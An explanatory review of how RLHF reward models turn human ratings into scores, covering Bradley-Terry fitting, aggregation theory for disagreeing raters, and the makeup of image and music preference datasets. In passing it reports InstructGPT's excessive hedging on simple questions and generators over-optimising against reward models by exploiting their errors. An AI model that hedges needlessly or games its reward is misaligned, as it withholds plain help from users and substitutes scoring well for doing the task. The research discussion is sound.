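# Whose Preferences Reward Models Encode in RLHF of Generative Models

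## How human ratings become a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for tuning generative models, which produce text, images or music from a written prompt. People judge a sample of the model's outputs. Developers train a second model, the reward model, on those judgements to score how much people would prefer any given output, usually taking its prompt into account. They then adjust the generative model so that its outputs score higher.

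Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the ideas behind RLHF to economics, philosophy and optimal control. Researchers first used it on Atari games and simulated robots, then on programs that summarise text. It became widely known through InstructGPT, OpenAI's tuned version of the language model GPT-3 (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). RLHF suits tasks that have no answer key, such as writing a poem, because nobody can write a program that picks the better of two poems the way one can check a sum. People can judge the poems instead, and Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* that they find it far easier to judge an answer than to produce one.

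"Human preference" is a loose name for what a reward model predicts. Ouyang and colleagues said that the preferences GPT-3 learned from their procedure came mostly from the people they had paid to judge its answers and from the researchers themselves, and they did not claim that these preferences represented human values at large. The steps of the procedure show how a particular group's preferences get into the score.

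### The loop, step by step

Training starts with a pretrained model, which has already learned the patterns of a large body of text, images or sound. Ouyang and colleagues first hired about 40 contractors to write examples of good answers, and tuned GPT-3 to imitate those examples. They then sampled four to nine answers to each prompt and had a contractor rank them. Each ranking contained between six and 36 pairs, so a modest amount of reading produced many comparisons. They trained the reward model on these comparisons, which came from about 33,000 prompts. Finally, the tuned GPT-3 answered about 31,000 prompts that had no human judgements. The reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

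Ratings of music become a reward in the same way. For *MusicRL*, Cideron, Girgin and colleagues (2024) put Google's music generator MusicLM on a public website. A user typed a prompt, received two 20-second clips, and could award a trophy to one. About 300,000 of these choices trained a reward model, which then scored new clips during the generator's training.

*Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) had an image generator draw a group of pictures for each prompt and scored them with PickScore, a reward model that other researchers had fitted to people's choices between images. *Flow-GRPO* subtracted the group's average score from each picture's score and divided the result by the spread of the group's scores. Training then made pictures that scored above average more likely and those below average less likely. The people whose choices shaped PickScore took no part in this training, and may never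 have seen a picture from the generator their choices influenced.

All three projects also charged the generator for drifting from its starting point. In simplified form, the tuning maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β · ln[ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

where x is the prompt, y the output, r the reward model's score, π(y | x) the probability that the generator now gives that output, and π₀(y | x) the probability it gave before tuning. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and β sets the price of each unit of drift.

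The penalty exists because a reward model is an approximation, and optimising hard against it can exploit its errors. When Liu and colleagues dropped the penalty from their preference experiment, image quality held up but the images lost variety. Cideron and colleagues reported that training over-optimised the reward based on their users' preferences in fewer than 2,000 steps, while two simpler rewards took around 10,000 steps to optimise.

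### Turning choices into scores

A comparison has a winner and a loser but no number. Most reward models get the number from a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Lambert derives it by supposing that each output has a hidden positive strength p, and that A beats B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). If the score r is the logarithm of that strength, the expression becomes

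P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any difference between two scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 1 and 3 give the same probability as scores of 101 and 103, and a score has no meaning on its own.

Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

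loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If 100 people compare two clips for the same prompt and 75 choose A, the total loss is −75 ln σ(d) − 25 ln σ(−d), where d = r(A) − r(B). The loss is smallest when σ(d) = 0.75, which gives d = ln(0.75 / 0.25) = ln 3, or about 1.10. The 25 votes for B keep the difference from growing further. At d = 2, the model would predict that 88% choose A, and the average loss per vote would rise from 0.56 to 0.63. The fitted difference is 1.10 whether the 25 people who chose B have different tastes or clicked carelessly.

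Real data seldom contain 100 votes on one pair. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues had only one contractor label most of their comparisons. A reward model can still estimate something like 75%, because it represents many different pairs similarly and so pools their votes. Which pairs it represents similarly depends a good deal on the model's starting point. The usual method, as Lambert describes it, is to take a pretrained language model and add a small final layer that outputs one number. Cideron and colleagues found in early tests that a reward model for music did no better than chance when trained from scratch, so they started from MusicLM itself.

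The size of the score difference matters again at the tuning stage. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the ideal solution to the penalised problem. In the notation above, the tuned generator's probability for an output is its old probability multiplied by e^(r/β), then rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to one. If the generator starts out equally likely to produce either of the two clips, the ideal solution with β = 1 makes A three times as likely as B, which matches the vote. With β = 0.1, the ratio is 3 to the tenth power, or 59,049 to 1. Actual training stops short of the ideal solution, but a weak penalty, which engineers set without consulting the voters, can turn a three-to-one majority into near unanimity in the output.

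### Ratings beside choices

A rater can also score one output at a time. A mean opinion score is the average of several raters' scores for the same output, usually on a scale from 1 to 5. Cideron and colleagues had three raters score the sound quality of each clip in a mix of human-made and generated music, then trained a model to predict the average.

Ratings show whether an output is any good, which choices between outputs do not. A person who picks the less bad of two bad clips leaves the same record as a person who picks the better of two excellent ones. But one rater's 4 may be another's 3, and comparisons avoid that problem because a rater only has to be consistent within a single pair. Some interfaces combine the two approaches by asking how much better one output is than the other. Lambert notes that the team behind the early versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model, used an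 eight-point scale of this kind and then, as is common, reduced the answers to a win or loss for training.

Researchers also convert scores into preferences. To compare their finished systems, Cideron and colleagues asked raters to score both clips of a pair from 1 to 5 and counted the higher score as a win. One tuned model won 65% of its comparisons with the original MusicLM, tied 22.1% and lost 12.9%. They reported this as a win rate of 83%, which excludes ties and divides wins by wins plus losses.

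Papers in this literature also often report two percentages that are easy to confuse. Preference accuracy is the share of held-out pairs (pairs not used in training) on which the reward model gives the higher score to the output that the human chose. Random guessing would get 50%. The agreement rate is the share of comparisons on which two human judgements of the same pair match.

A reward model's accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how often people agree with each other. In the example where A gets 75 of 100 votes, a model that scores A higher matches 75 of them, and no single pair of scores can do better. Two people drawn at random from a large crowd with that split would agree only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), so a reward model can legitimately agree with people more often than they agree with each other.

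Ouyang and colleagues reported that their training contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. In a separate experiment, they divided the contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the preferences of the contractors who had supplied the training data with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the group left out with 69.6% accuracy. The small drop suggests that the models learned more than the habits of particular contractors, although all the contractors were hired through the same process.

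Both numbers are lower for music. Cideron and colleagues' reward model correctly predicted 60% of about 15,000 held-out choices. Team members who judged 156 of the users' pairs also matched the user's choice 60% of the time, which the team read as a sign of how subjective musical taste is. That is plausible, but the sampling error with 156 pairs is nearly eight points either way. The users had also written the prompts, so they knew what they wanted better than the team could.

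### What a rater may be judging

In practice, "prefer" covers at least three judgements, though so far it has stood for only one. Prompt adherence is how well an output does what the prompt asked. Technical quality is freedom from defects, such as noise in a recording or distorted hands in a picture. Overall appeal, which papers on music often call musicality, is how much a person likes the output as a whole.

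Cideron and colleagues give the prompt "upbeat workout music", which shows why judgments of prompt adherence, technical quality and personal preference can differ. Both a retro guitar solo and a techno-pop beat satisfy it. If the guitar clip were a clean recording and the techno-pop clip had an audible crackle, a rater judging prompt adherence should call it a tie, while one judging technical quality should pick the guitar. A rater who wants music for a run and can't stand guitar solos will pick the techno-pop despite the crackle. If that rater's choice goes into the dataset, it records that techno-pop beat guitar but not the reason.

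Researchers can keep quality and prompt adherence apart by measuring them separately. Cideron and colleagues told their raters to judge sound quality alone and used a pretrained model called MuLan, rather than raters, to measure how closely the audio matched the text. Ouyang and colleagues collected a rating of overall quality from 1 to 7 and a separate yes-or-no label for whether the answer had failed to follow the instruction. PickScore, by contrast, gives one number that, according to Liu and colleagues, reflects both the match with the prompt and the picture's visual quality, so a generator tuned on that number can raise it by improving either one.

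### What the learned score depends on

A reward model's score depends on who the raters were, what they were told to judge, which outputs they saw, and which pretrained model the developers turned into the reward model. Changing any of these may change the score for the same output, even if the training procedure stays the same.

Ratings may come from selected raters, whom a developer recruits, screens, instructs and usually pays, or from users, who came to the system for their own purposes. Cideron and colleagues trained on users' choices partly because paid raters often live in different countries from the users and have different reasons for taking part. They still used selected raters to evaluate the result, and they list that mismatch as a limitation.

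The same rater can properly favour an answer under one set of instructions and reject it under another. When a user asked for something harmful, Ouyang and colleagues gave priority to helpfulness in the training data, but in the final evaluations they told contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. Ouyang and colleagues also suspected that InstructGPT's excessive hedging on simple questions came partly from their instruction to reward humility about what one knows. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) shows that the wording of a question can determine whose view a rating reflects, which need not be the rater's own. A rater who is asked which output best fits company policy is applying the developer's view, and a rater who is asked whether most people would find an output offensive is estimating other people's views.

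The outputs shown to raters also limit what a reward model can learn. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is only better than the alternatives shown, and every answer in the set may be wrong. If none of the clips for "upbeat workout music" contains a samba, the votes give no direct evidence about samba, and the reward model has to extrapolate to score one. For this reason, Lambert advises collecting judgements on outputs from the model being trained or a closely related one. Cideron and colleagues could not quite do this, because their users had heard a different version of MusicLM from the one the researchers later tuned.

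The pretrained model is the least obvious of the four influences, since no rater helps create it. Christian and colleagues examined ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama language models and some on Google's Gemma. Each model scored single-word answers to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than the Gemma-based models did, and words about relationships, such as "friends", lower. The difference was medium-sized by the usual statistical convention. When the same developer trained a Llama version and a Gemma version on the same preference data, the Llama version's top answers were variations of "Freedom" and the Gemma version's were variations of "Love".

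Christian and colleagues found the same split in the word probabilities of the underlying language models, before any reward training. It reappeared when they trained their own reward models from the two families with identical data and settings. One-word answers are a narrow test, and the effect could be much larger or smaller on full-length replies. Still, two reward models trained on exactly the same ratings can give different scores, so different scores alone are not evidence that the raters differed.

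## Theory: what one reward learns from people who disagree

A reward model gives each output a single score, even when raters want different things. Theorists have shown that when raters disagree, this score is generally not the average of what they want, and that anonymous votes do not contain enough information to recover that average.

### Noise and disagreement leave the same votes

Suppose clip A wins 60% of its comparisons with clip B. The Bradley–Terry fit puts A's reward ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, above B's. At least three different populations would produce that result:

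- Everyone slightly prefers A, and each person would pick it six times in ten.
- 60% of people always pick A, and 40% always pick B.
- 20% of people always pick A. The other 80% have no preference and toss a coin because the form makes them choose.

The training loss depends only on the vote counts, so the fitted difference is 0.41 in every case. But a developer ought to treat these populations differently. Averaging makes sense if people are unsure, but two groups with firm, opposing preferences may need different outputs, and people with no preference need a form that lets them say so.

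*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that, in general, anonymous forced choices between answers A and B determine only the average preference, which is A's vote share minus B's. They don't determine persistent disagreement (the variance in individual leanings between people) or the share of answers that would be ties or refusals if the form allowed them. With a 60/40 split, the average preference is 0.2, but persistent disagreement could be anywhere from 0 to 0.96, and ties or refusals could make up from 0 to 80% of answers.

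Asking the same person twice helps distinguish the three populations. Two people drawn at random disagree 48% of the time in all three (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). One person answering twice would contradict themselves 48% of the time in the unsure population, never in the divided one, and 40% of the time in the mostly indifferent one. Saravanan and colleagues show that the gap between the two rates is always half the persistent disagreement. Their proof assumes that the second answer is a fresh judgement, so a rater who remembers their first answer will seem to have firmer preferences than they do. Repeated questions still do not reveal ties, so the form has to offer a "no preference" option to record them.

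In simulations that Saravanan and colleagues built to match the theory, a decision rule given 512 anonymous votes per comparison chose the right treatment little more often than guessing would. The rule chose reliably only when they added both repeats and answers with a tie option. Most of Ouyang and colleagues' comparisons have only one label each, and so have no repeats.

### When a minority cares more

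Ambiguity about noise would matter less if the reward at least ranked outputs by how much good they do on average. It need not do that either. Let a person's utility be a number for how much they value an output, and suppose that 60% of raters value A above B by 3 units while 40% value B above A by 10. Each rater chooses by the logistic formula, so the first group picks A about 95% of the time and the second almost never does. A's share of the votes is

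0.6 × σ(3) + 0.4 × σ(−10) ≈ 0.572

and its fitted reward is ln(0.572/0.428), or about 0.29, higher than B's. The average utility difference is 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 10 = −2.2, so B is better on average by 2.2 units. A generator tuned on this reward moves towards the clip with the lower average utility.

The result depends on the sizes of the groups:

| Share who favour A | A's share of votes | Fitted reward, A minus B | Average utility, A minus B |
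|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.6% | −0.09 | −3.5 |
| 60% | 57.2% | +0.29 | −2.2 |
| 70% | 66.7% | +0.69 | −0.9 |
| 80% | 76.2% | +1.16 | +0.4 |

The fitted reward ranks A higher once 52.5% of raters favour it, but A has the higher average utility only once 76.9% (10/13) do. Between those shares, the two rankings are opposite. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives a more lopsided case, in which 90% of users slightly prefer a response that the other 10% find offensive. The majority's response gets the higher reward, although its average utility is lower.

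A better algorithm could not determine from the votes alone which option has the higher average utility, because the same votes are compatible with opposite answers. If every rater valued A above B by 0.29, the votes would split exactly as they do in the 60/40 example, but A, not B, would have the higher average utility.

### Borda count

With two outputs, the fitted reward simply follows the majority. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what happens with more. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but that the reward model does not receive as input. The rater's identity is one example, and the instructions the rater was following are another. Under hidden context, they prove, standard preference learning ranks outputs by their Borda count:

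BC(a) = the average, over all alternatives b, of P(a preferred to b)

An output that beats three alternatives 90%, 60% and 30% of the time has an average win rate of 60%. This average is called the Borda count, after an election rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks lower.

This happens because, at the minimum of the loss, each output's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equals its actual average win rate (apart from a small correction when training penalises large scores). Raising an output's score raises its predicted win rate, so outputs that win more often end up with higher scores. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward that can take any value for any output. A real reward model is a neural network trained on limited data, so it may not reach the result the theorem describes. The theorem also determines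 only the order of the scores, not their sizes.

Borda count is sometimes harmless because it can rank outputs in the same order as average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it does so when people's deviations from the average are independent between outputs and follow the same distribution for each, under a mild further condition. Careless clicking may produce deviations like these. Disagreement between two camps does not, because a person's view of one output then predicts their view of another.

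They also show that, if people always choose what they value more, Borda count amounts to replacing each person's utility for an output with its percentile in that person's ranking of all the outputs, then averaging the percentiles across people. That usually shrinks extreme utilities. In their example, most customers of a college-admissions chatbot are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This saves the majority a little reading but deprives poorer students of information they need to pay for college. Shrinking extremes can also be useful, since a system that catered to whoever felt most strongly could be dangerous.

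### The outputs in the dataset change the ranking

The reward depends on an average over alternatives, so adding an alternative can change which clip ranks higher. With a third clip, C, added to the two-group example, the 60% group gives A, B and C utilities of 3, 0 and −5, and the 40% group gives them 0, 10 and 5. Neither group likes C best. B beats C 99% of the time, because both groups prefer B, while A beats C only 60% of the time. If raters see every pair equally often, B wins 71% of its comparisons with the other clips and A wins 59%. B now has the higher reward, although neither group's utilities for A and B have changed.

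The move happens to favour the clip with the higher average utility, but it can also favour the one with the lower. In one of Shirali and colleagues' examples, raising a third response's share of the dataset from 2% to 4% makes the response with the lower average utility rank first. Collecting more votes of the same kind does not fix this, because the theorem already assumes unlimited data.

Shirali and colleagues tested how common such reversals might be using 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated a reward for each answer option in each group of respondents, then computed Borda rankings under different sampling schemes. At least one scheme changed the ranking in 306 questions (20%) and the top choice in 136. For half of those 306 questions, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability from some options to others was enough to change the ranking. This suggests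 that reversals can occur without contrived preferences, but the 20% is not an estimate for image or music data, because survey respondents were not comparing outputs and the rewards come from an assumed choice model.

In RLHF, the alternatives are whatever outputs the generator produced for the raters, so two projects with the same raters and instructions could still learn different rankings. Raters can also exploit this dependence on the alternatives. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count gives people a reason to misreport their preferences, because a rater who wants A to finish above B can vote against B in every comparison, even when the other output is worse.

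### Why average reward is the usual target

Direct alignment tunes a generator on people's choices without training a separate reward model. The most widely used method, direct preference optimization (DPO), treats β · ln[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] as the reward, where β, π and π₀ are the same as in the penalised objective described earlier. Shirali and colleagues prove that this implied reward also follows Borda count.

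In one of their examples, a third of users strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium length. Medium has the lowest average reward, yet DPO ranks it first. The margin is tiny, since medium wins only 50.3% of its comparisons with either long or short summaries.

Suppose a developer must serve several types of user with one generator and knows each type's reward. One argument for maximising the average reward starts from the fact that choices reveal only differences between rewards. Adding the same number to all of one type's rewards leaves those differences unchanged, so it should not change how a sound rule ranks outputs. Ranking by average reward meets this condition, because every output's average rises by the same amount. Maximising the reward of the worst-off type does not. Suppose one type's rewards are 3 for output A and 0 for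 output B, and the other's are 0 for A and 10 for B. Adding 10 to the first type's rewards makes B the winner, while adding 20 to the second type's makes A the winner.

They prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums pass the test. Equal weight for each person is the natural default, though the proof does not require it. The proof covers only rules that score an output using that output's rewards alone. It does not cover Borda count, which also depends on the alternatives, and it would not cover a worst-off rule that measured every group's gain over an agreed baseline output.

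### What the average requires, and what it costs

Anonymous votes cannot reveal the average reward, and one of Shirali and colleagues' proofs shows one reason why. If 99% of the two-group population becomes indifferent and the remaining 1% cares 100 times as much as before, B's average lead is still 2.2, but A wins about 50.1% of the votes. Shrinking the minority further, while making it care proportionally more, brings the vote arbitrarily close to an even split, so no fixed number of votes can settle the ranking.

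Even a little information about the raters helps. A developer can estimate how much reward differences vary between people if the dataset records which choices came from the same person, even anonymously. The calculation is essentially the comparison of repeated answers that Saravanan and colleagues use. Shirali and colleagues use this variance to correct DPO. In a simulation with three types of rater and 40 possible responses, plain DPO favoured a compromise in the middle, while the corrected version moved towards the responses with the highest average reward.

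The correction is an approximation and works best when differences are small. In the 60/40 example, where the camps are 13 units apart, it would give A an impossible 156% of the votes.

An exact method needs much more: a label from every type on every pair. Two properties then matter. A method is consistent if it approaches the right answer as data accumulate, and sample-efficient if it makes good use of the data it has. Shirali and colleagues construct a consistent training loss that uses only unanimous pairs. It works because the logistic formula gives each rater odds of e^d for choosing A, where d is that rater's utility difference. Multiplying the odds adds the differences, so

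P(all choose A | all agree) = σ(d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)

and the sum is n times the average.

In the running example, a panel of three raters from the larger group and two from the smaller has a sum of 3 × 3 − 2 × 10 = −11, which correctly favours B. But such a panel would be unanimous only about once in 9,400 times, and the rest of the labels are discarded. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types and logistic choices, any consistent direct alignment loss that depends on the outputs only through the generator's probabilities must discard the pairs on which the types disagree.

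They tested the unanimity method by tuning the language model Llama-3-8B on conversations relabelled by three simulated types of user, who preferred different response lengths. Agreement with the true average reward rose from 89.6% to 93.9% for reward models and from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO. But to build the dataset, they redrew the simulated labels for each pair until all three types agreed, which would be expensive with people.

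Developers can avoid the conflict if they are willing to train reward models, which DPO is designed to avoid. They can train a separate one for each type of rater, average the scores, relabel the dataset with the result, and then run ordinary DPO. This requires extra training and storage, and they still need to know which type each rater belongs to.

### Possible remedies

The easiest remedy would be a better voting rule applied to the same anonymous votes. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much any rule could help. It scales utilities to between 0 and 1 and uses a number s for how sharply choices respond to them. In these units, the running example has s = 10 and utility differences of 0.3 and 1. If each group's less-liked clip is worth 0, A has an average utility of 0.18 and B has 0.40, so choosing A instead of B reduces average utility by a factor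 of 2.2. Distortion is the largest such factor over all possible populations.

For large s and no limit on how far the generator may drift, RLHF's distortion is at least about s. A rule called maximal lotteries reduces this to about s/2, and no rule can do better if each user supplies one comparison. Maximal lotteries chooses a random mix of outputs that no other mix would beat on average in head-to-head votes. With a limit on drift, maximal lotteries keeps the same guarantee, while RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with s. These are worst-case results, and distortion may be much lower in real populations. With only two clips, maximal lotteries picks the majority's choice, so A still wins the running example.

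Another approach keeps the disagreement in the reward model's output. Siththaranjan and colleagues train a model to give each response a distribution of scores instead of one number. They tested it on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on this mixture scored the harmful response higher for 25.1% of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. Scoring each response by the bottom 1% of its distribution cut this to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. The improvement came from using the bottom of the distribution, because the same distributional model did worse than the ordinary one, at 32.1%, when each response was scored by its average.

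The spread of such a distribution includes carelessness as well as disagreement, so it does not solve the identification problem. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) adds that pairwise choices cannot determine both the mean and the spread when the scores follow a bell curve. Doubling every mean and every spread changes neither the predicted choices nor the order of the outputs, so the size of a given spread cannot be worked out from the choices. The paper proposes collecting extra judgements of single outputs against two fixed thresholds.

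A developer who knows the groups can instead learn one reward for each and state how to combine them. In the running example, weighting each person equally selects B, majority rule selects A, and a system that knows who is asking can give each group its favourite. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) extends this to individuals by modelling each user's reward as a weighted sum of shared rewards, which requires a record of who gave each label. When no such record exists, some methods try to infer the groups from the votes. The survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that pairwise labels can mix the groups' signals in ways that cannot be separated without more structure or richer feedback, such as a third answer option.

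Margins ask for less. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, change the training loss to

loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

where m runs from 0 for an evenly split vote to 1 for a unanimous one. Training therefore pushes scores further apart where people agree. Having no repeated human votes, they asked a language model for ten judgements of each pair. They then tested the reward model on 150 pairs for which three people had estimated how a group of ten would vote. On the 106 prompts with several acceptable answers, the correlation between the model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.572 to 0.626, and on the other 44 it barely moved. That is a small gain on a small test.

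A margin also measures only the size of the majority. All three 60/40 populations would get m = 0.2, and the majority's choice would still win. Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not settle how to represent minority views. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) fits a scale to the choices but does not assume that the scale measures rater error, because disagreement may be legitimate.

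### Comparing one person's utility with another's

The claim that B is better by 2.2 assumes that a unit of utility is worth the same in both groups. Economists have long objected that people's choices cannot establish this. If the second group's units were worth a fifth as much, its difference would be 2 instead of 10, and A would be better by 1.0.

The logistic model supplies a common unit, but that unit measures how consistently people choose, which need not match how much they care. A difference of 3 means that a person picks their favourite 95% of the time, and a difference of 10 means that they pick the other option about once in 22,000 choices. A sound engineer may pick the cleaner recording every time and hardly care. Small errors can also change the estimate a lot. If a random 2% of clicks landed on the wrong clip, the second group's apparent difference would drop from 10 to about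 3.9, and the estimated average would switch to favouring A. Both Shirali and colleagues and Gölz and colleagues apply one choice formula to everybody, so their averages rely on this unit.

The objection gives good reason to distrust the figure of 2.2. It doesn't affect much of the theory, because the results on noise, ties and the choice of alternatives concern only votes. It also doesn't favour the standard method, because Borda count weighs people against one another too. It gives everyone's percentiles equal weight, and those percentiles depend on which outputs the generator happened to produce.

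Shirali and colleagues call the choice of aggregation rule a social and policy question. They acknowledge that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people extra weight, and that in some settings choice probabilities may define the goal better, because a reward function may not exist. Sometimes evidence from outside the votes makes it easy to compare how much different people stand to lose. Most people could tell without a theory of utility that losing the money for college is worse than reading an irrelevant paragraph about the Pell Grant.

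## Records of data collection: who the raters were and what they were asked

Along with the votes themselves, several of the corrections above need a tie option, a record of which votes came from the same person, or some knowledge of which groups voted. Whether a dataset has these, and what its votes mean, depends on how its makers collected it. Datasets that are all described as "human preferences" differ a good deal in who voted and what question the voters answered.

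### Users judging their own prompts

For *Pick-a-Pic* (2023), Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues collected the choices used to train PickScore through a public web app for generating images, which they advertised on Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit. A user wrote a prompt, saw two images, and picked one or declared a tie. The app then replaced the rejected image with a new one, and the user judged again, until they changed the prompt. The 6,394 users made 968,965 judgements on 66,798 prompts, an average of about 150 per user and 14 or 15 per prompt.

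Because the winning picture stays on the screen, one that a user likes early can collect a long run of wins from that user. Kirstain and colleagues reduced the effect of such runs by weighting each example less the more often its prompt appeared. This keeps a few prompts from dominating PickScore, but a few users still can, because one person can write many prompts. PickScore was therefore trained mostly on heavy users' choices, although its test set contains one comparison from each of 500 users.

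Pick-a-Pic has two features that the theory calls for. Users could declare a tie, which in pilot runs produced more engagement and better agreement than forcing a choice. The data also include anonymous user identifiers, so researchers can group each person's choices. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) used the identifiers to study the 631 users with the most comparisons.

Kirstain and colleagues still selected users to some extent. They required people to log in with a Gmail or Discord account and banned those who generated explicit images, ran several copies of the app at once or judged images implausibly fast.

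Google's MusicLM site, where Cideron and colleagues collected their 300,000 choices, recorded less. The trophy was optional, and the team kept only choices from people who had listened to both clips. A missing trophy might mean that the clips were equally good, both were poor, or the user had left. The team gave users no instructions so that they would judge by overall taste, without being steered towards particular musical attributes. The site also offered a list of ready-made prompts, so some users judged clips for prompts they had not written themselves.

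Music Arena, a live site for comparing music generators, lets users vote for either clip, for a tie, or for "both bad". A "both bad" vote records a judgement of quality that a simple choice between clips does not, but researchers tend to discard these votes. Ma, Xia and colleagues (2026) started *CMI-RewardBench* with 2,800 logged comparisons and removed failed generations, ties and "both bad" votes, which left 1,340. In *TuneJury*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) kept ties, counting each as half a vote for each clip, but also dropped "both bad" votes.

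### Raters chosen by researchers

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues gave applicants a screening test and chose raters partly by how closely their rankings of answers matched the researchers' own. The reward model therefore learned, to some extent, from people who already agreed with OpenAI's staff.

More recent studies mostly screen raters by background. Grötschla, Solak and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies*, recruited over 2,500 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They admitted only fluent English speakers aged 18 to 34 who used music streaming services. Each participant compared six pairs of ten-second instrumental clips and had to pass an attention check that paired a good recording with static. The dataset, AIME, contains 15,600 comparisons.

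*Aligning Text-to-Music Evaluation with Human Preferences* (Huang, Novack and colleagues, 2025) introduced MusicPrefs, a dataset built with workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers compared 2,520 pairs of clips, 120 for each possible pairing of seven music generators.

Other teams wanted specialists. For *SongEval*, Yao, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 16 annotators rate 2,399 complete songs, with four annotators to a song, at $5 per song. If they shared the work equally, each listened to about 35 hours of music. Yao and colleagues say in the main text that the annotators had formal musical education, but in the appendix they give a looser standard, "musical background or relevant auditory experience", which a sound technician could presumably meet without having studied music.

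*The ICASSP 2026 Automatic Song Aesthetics Evaluation Challenge* (2026), a competition to predict song ratings, used SongEval as its training data, which extends the influence of SongEval's raters beyond the original dataset. Experts with formal musical backgrounds rated the test songs, so a winning model is good at predicting experts' ratings but may or may not be good at predicting the public's.

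Ma and colleagues also used people they call experts. Their dataset, CMI-Pref, consists of 4,027 comparisons by 31 annotators. For images, *ImageReward* (2023) recruited raters through a professional annotation company, and most had at least a college-level education.

Some preference labels come from a model instead of human raters. Ma and colleagues had Qwen3-Omni, a language model that can process audio, compare about 130,000 pairs of clips. They presented each pair in both orders and kept the roughly 110,000 pairs for which the model's answers were consistent. They trained their reward model first on these labels and then on human ratings.

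The table sets the human datasets side by side.

| Dataset and source | Raters | Prompt | What they judged | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic, Kirstain and colleagues | Web users reached through social media | Their own | Preferred image, or a tie | 968,965 judgements |
| MusicLM choices, Cideron and colleagues | Users of a public Google site | Their own, or a suggested one | Favourite clip, with no instructions | 300,000 pairs |
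| MusicLM sound quality, Cideron and colleagues | Selected raters, three per clip | Not part of the task | Technical quality alone, from 1 to 5 | Total not given |
| Music Arena, as used by Ma and colleagues | Users of a live comparison site | Their own | Better clip, a tie, or both bad | 2,800 comparisons, 1,340 after filtering |
| ImageReward, *ImageReward* | Hired through an annotation company | Supplied | Prompt adherence, technical quality and harmlessness, then an overall ranking | 136,892 pairs from 8,878 prompts |
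| AIME, Grötschla and colleagues | Over 2,500 Prolific participants aged 18 to 34 | Three supplied tags | Preferred clip in half the questions, better match to the tags in the other half | 15,600 comparisons |
| MusicPrefs, Huang and colleagues | Mechanical Turk workers | Hidden | Technical quality and musicality separately, with ties | 2,520 pairs |
| SongEval, Yao and colleagues | 16 annotators with musical backgrounds | Not among the criteria | Five aesthetic criteria, from 1 to 5 | 2,399 songs |
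| CMI-Pref, Ma and colleagues | 31 annotators described as experts | Supplied, to be read first | Prompt adherence and musicality separately, with confidence | 4,027 pairs |

### How instructions become part of the preference

Instructions to raters can change a reward even if nobody's taste changes. Suppose the prompt is "a red bicycle against a blue door". Image A shows a beautifully lit harbour with no bicycle. Image B shows the bicycle and the door but looks flat and a little blurred. Suppose also that, without instructions on how to choose, 70 of 100 raters would pick B because it matches the prompt.

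Suppose 100 raters compare image A, which looks better, with image B, which shows the bicycle the prompt asked for. Using their own judgment, 30 would choose A and 70 would choose B, so the fitted reward for A minus that for B would be ln(30/70), or −0.85. Suppose the researchers instead tell raters to put image quality first whenever it conflicts with the prompt. If 90 raters obey and the other ten split 3 to 7 as before, A gets 93 votes and the difference becomes ln(93/7), or +2.59. A generator tuned on this reward would learn to favor attractive images even when they don't match the prompt, although most of the raters would have preferred B.

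The rule also raises the probability that two randomly chosen raters agree, from 58% to 87%. High agreement in a dataset can therefore come from clear instructions as well as shared taste.

The raters for *ImageReward* scored each image on prompt adherence, technical quality and harmlessness, then ranked the images overall. Their guide told them how to handle conflicts between the criteria. Researchers need some rule like this to get one overall ranking from several criteria, but it means the ranking reflects both the raters' opinion of the pictures and the researchers' opinion of which faults matter most.

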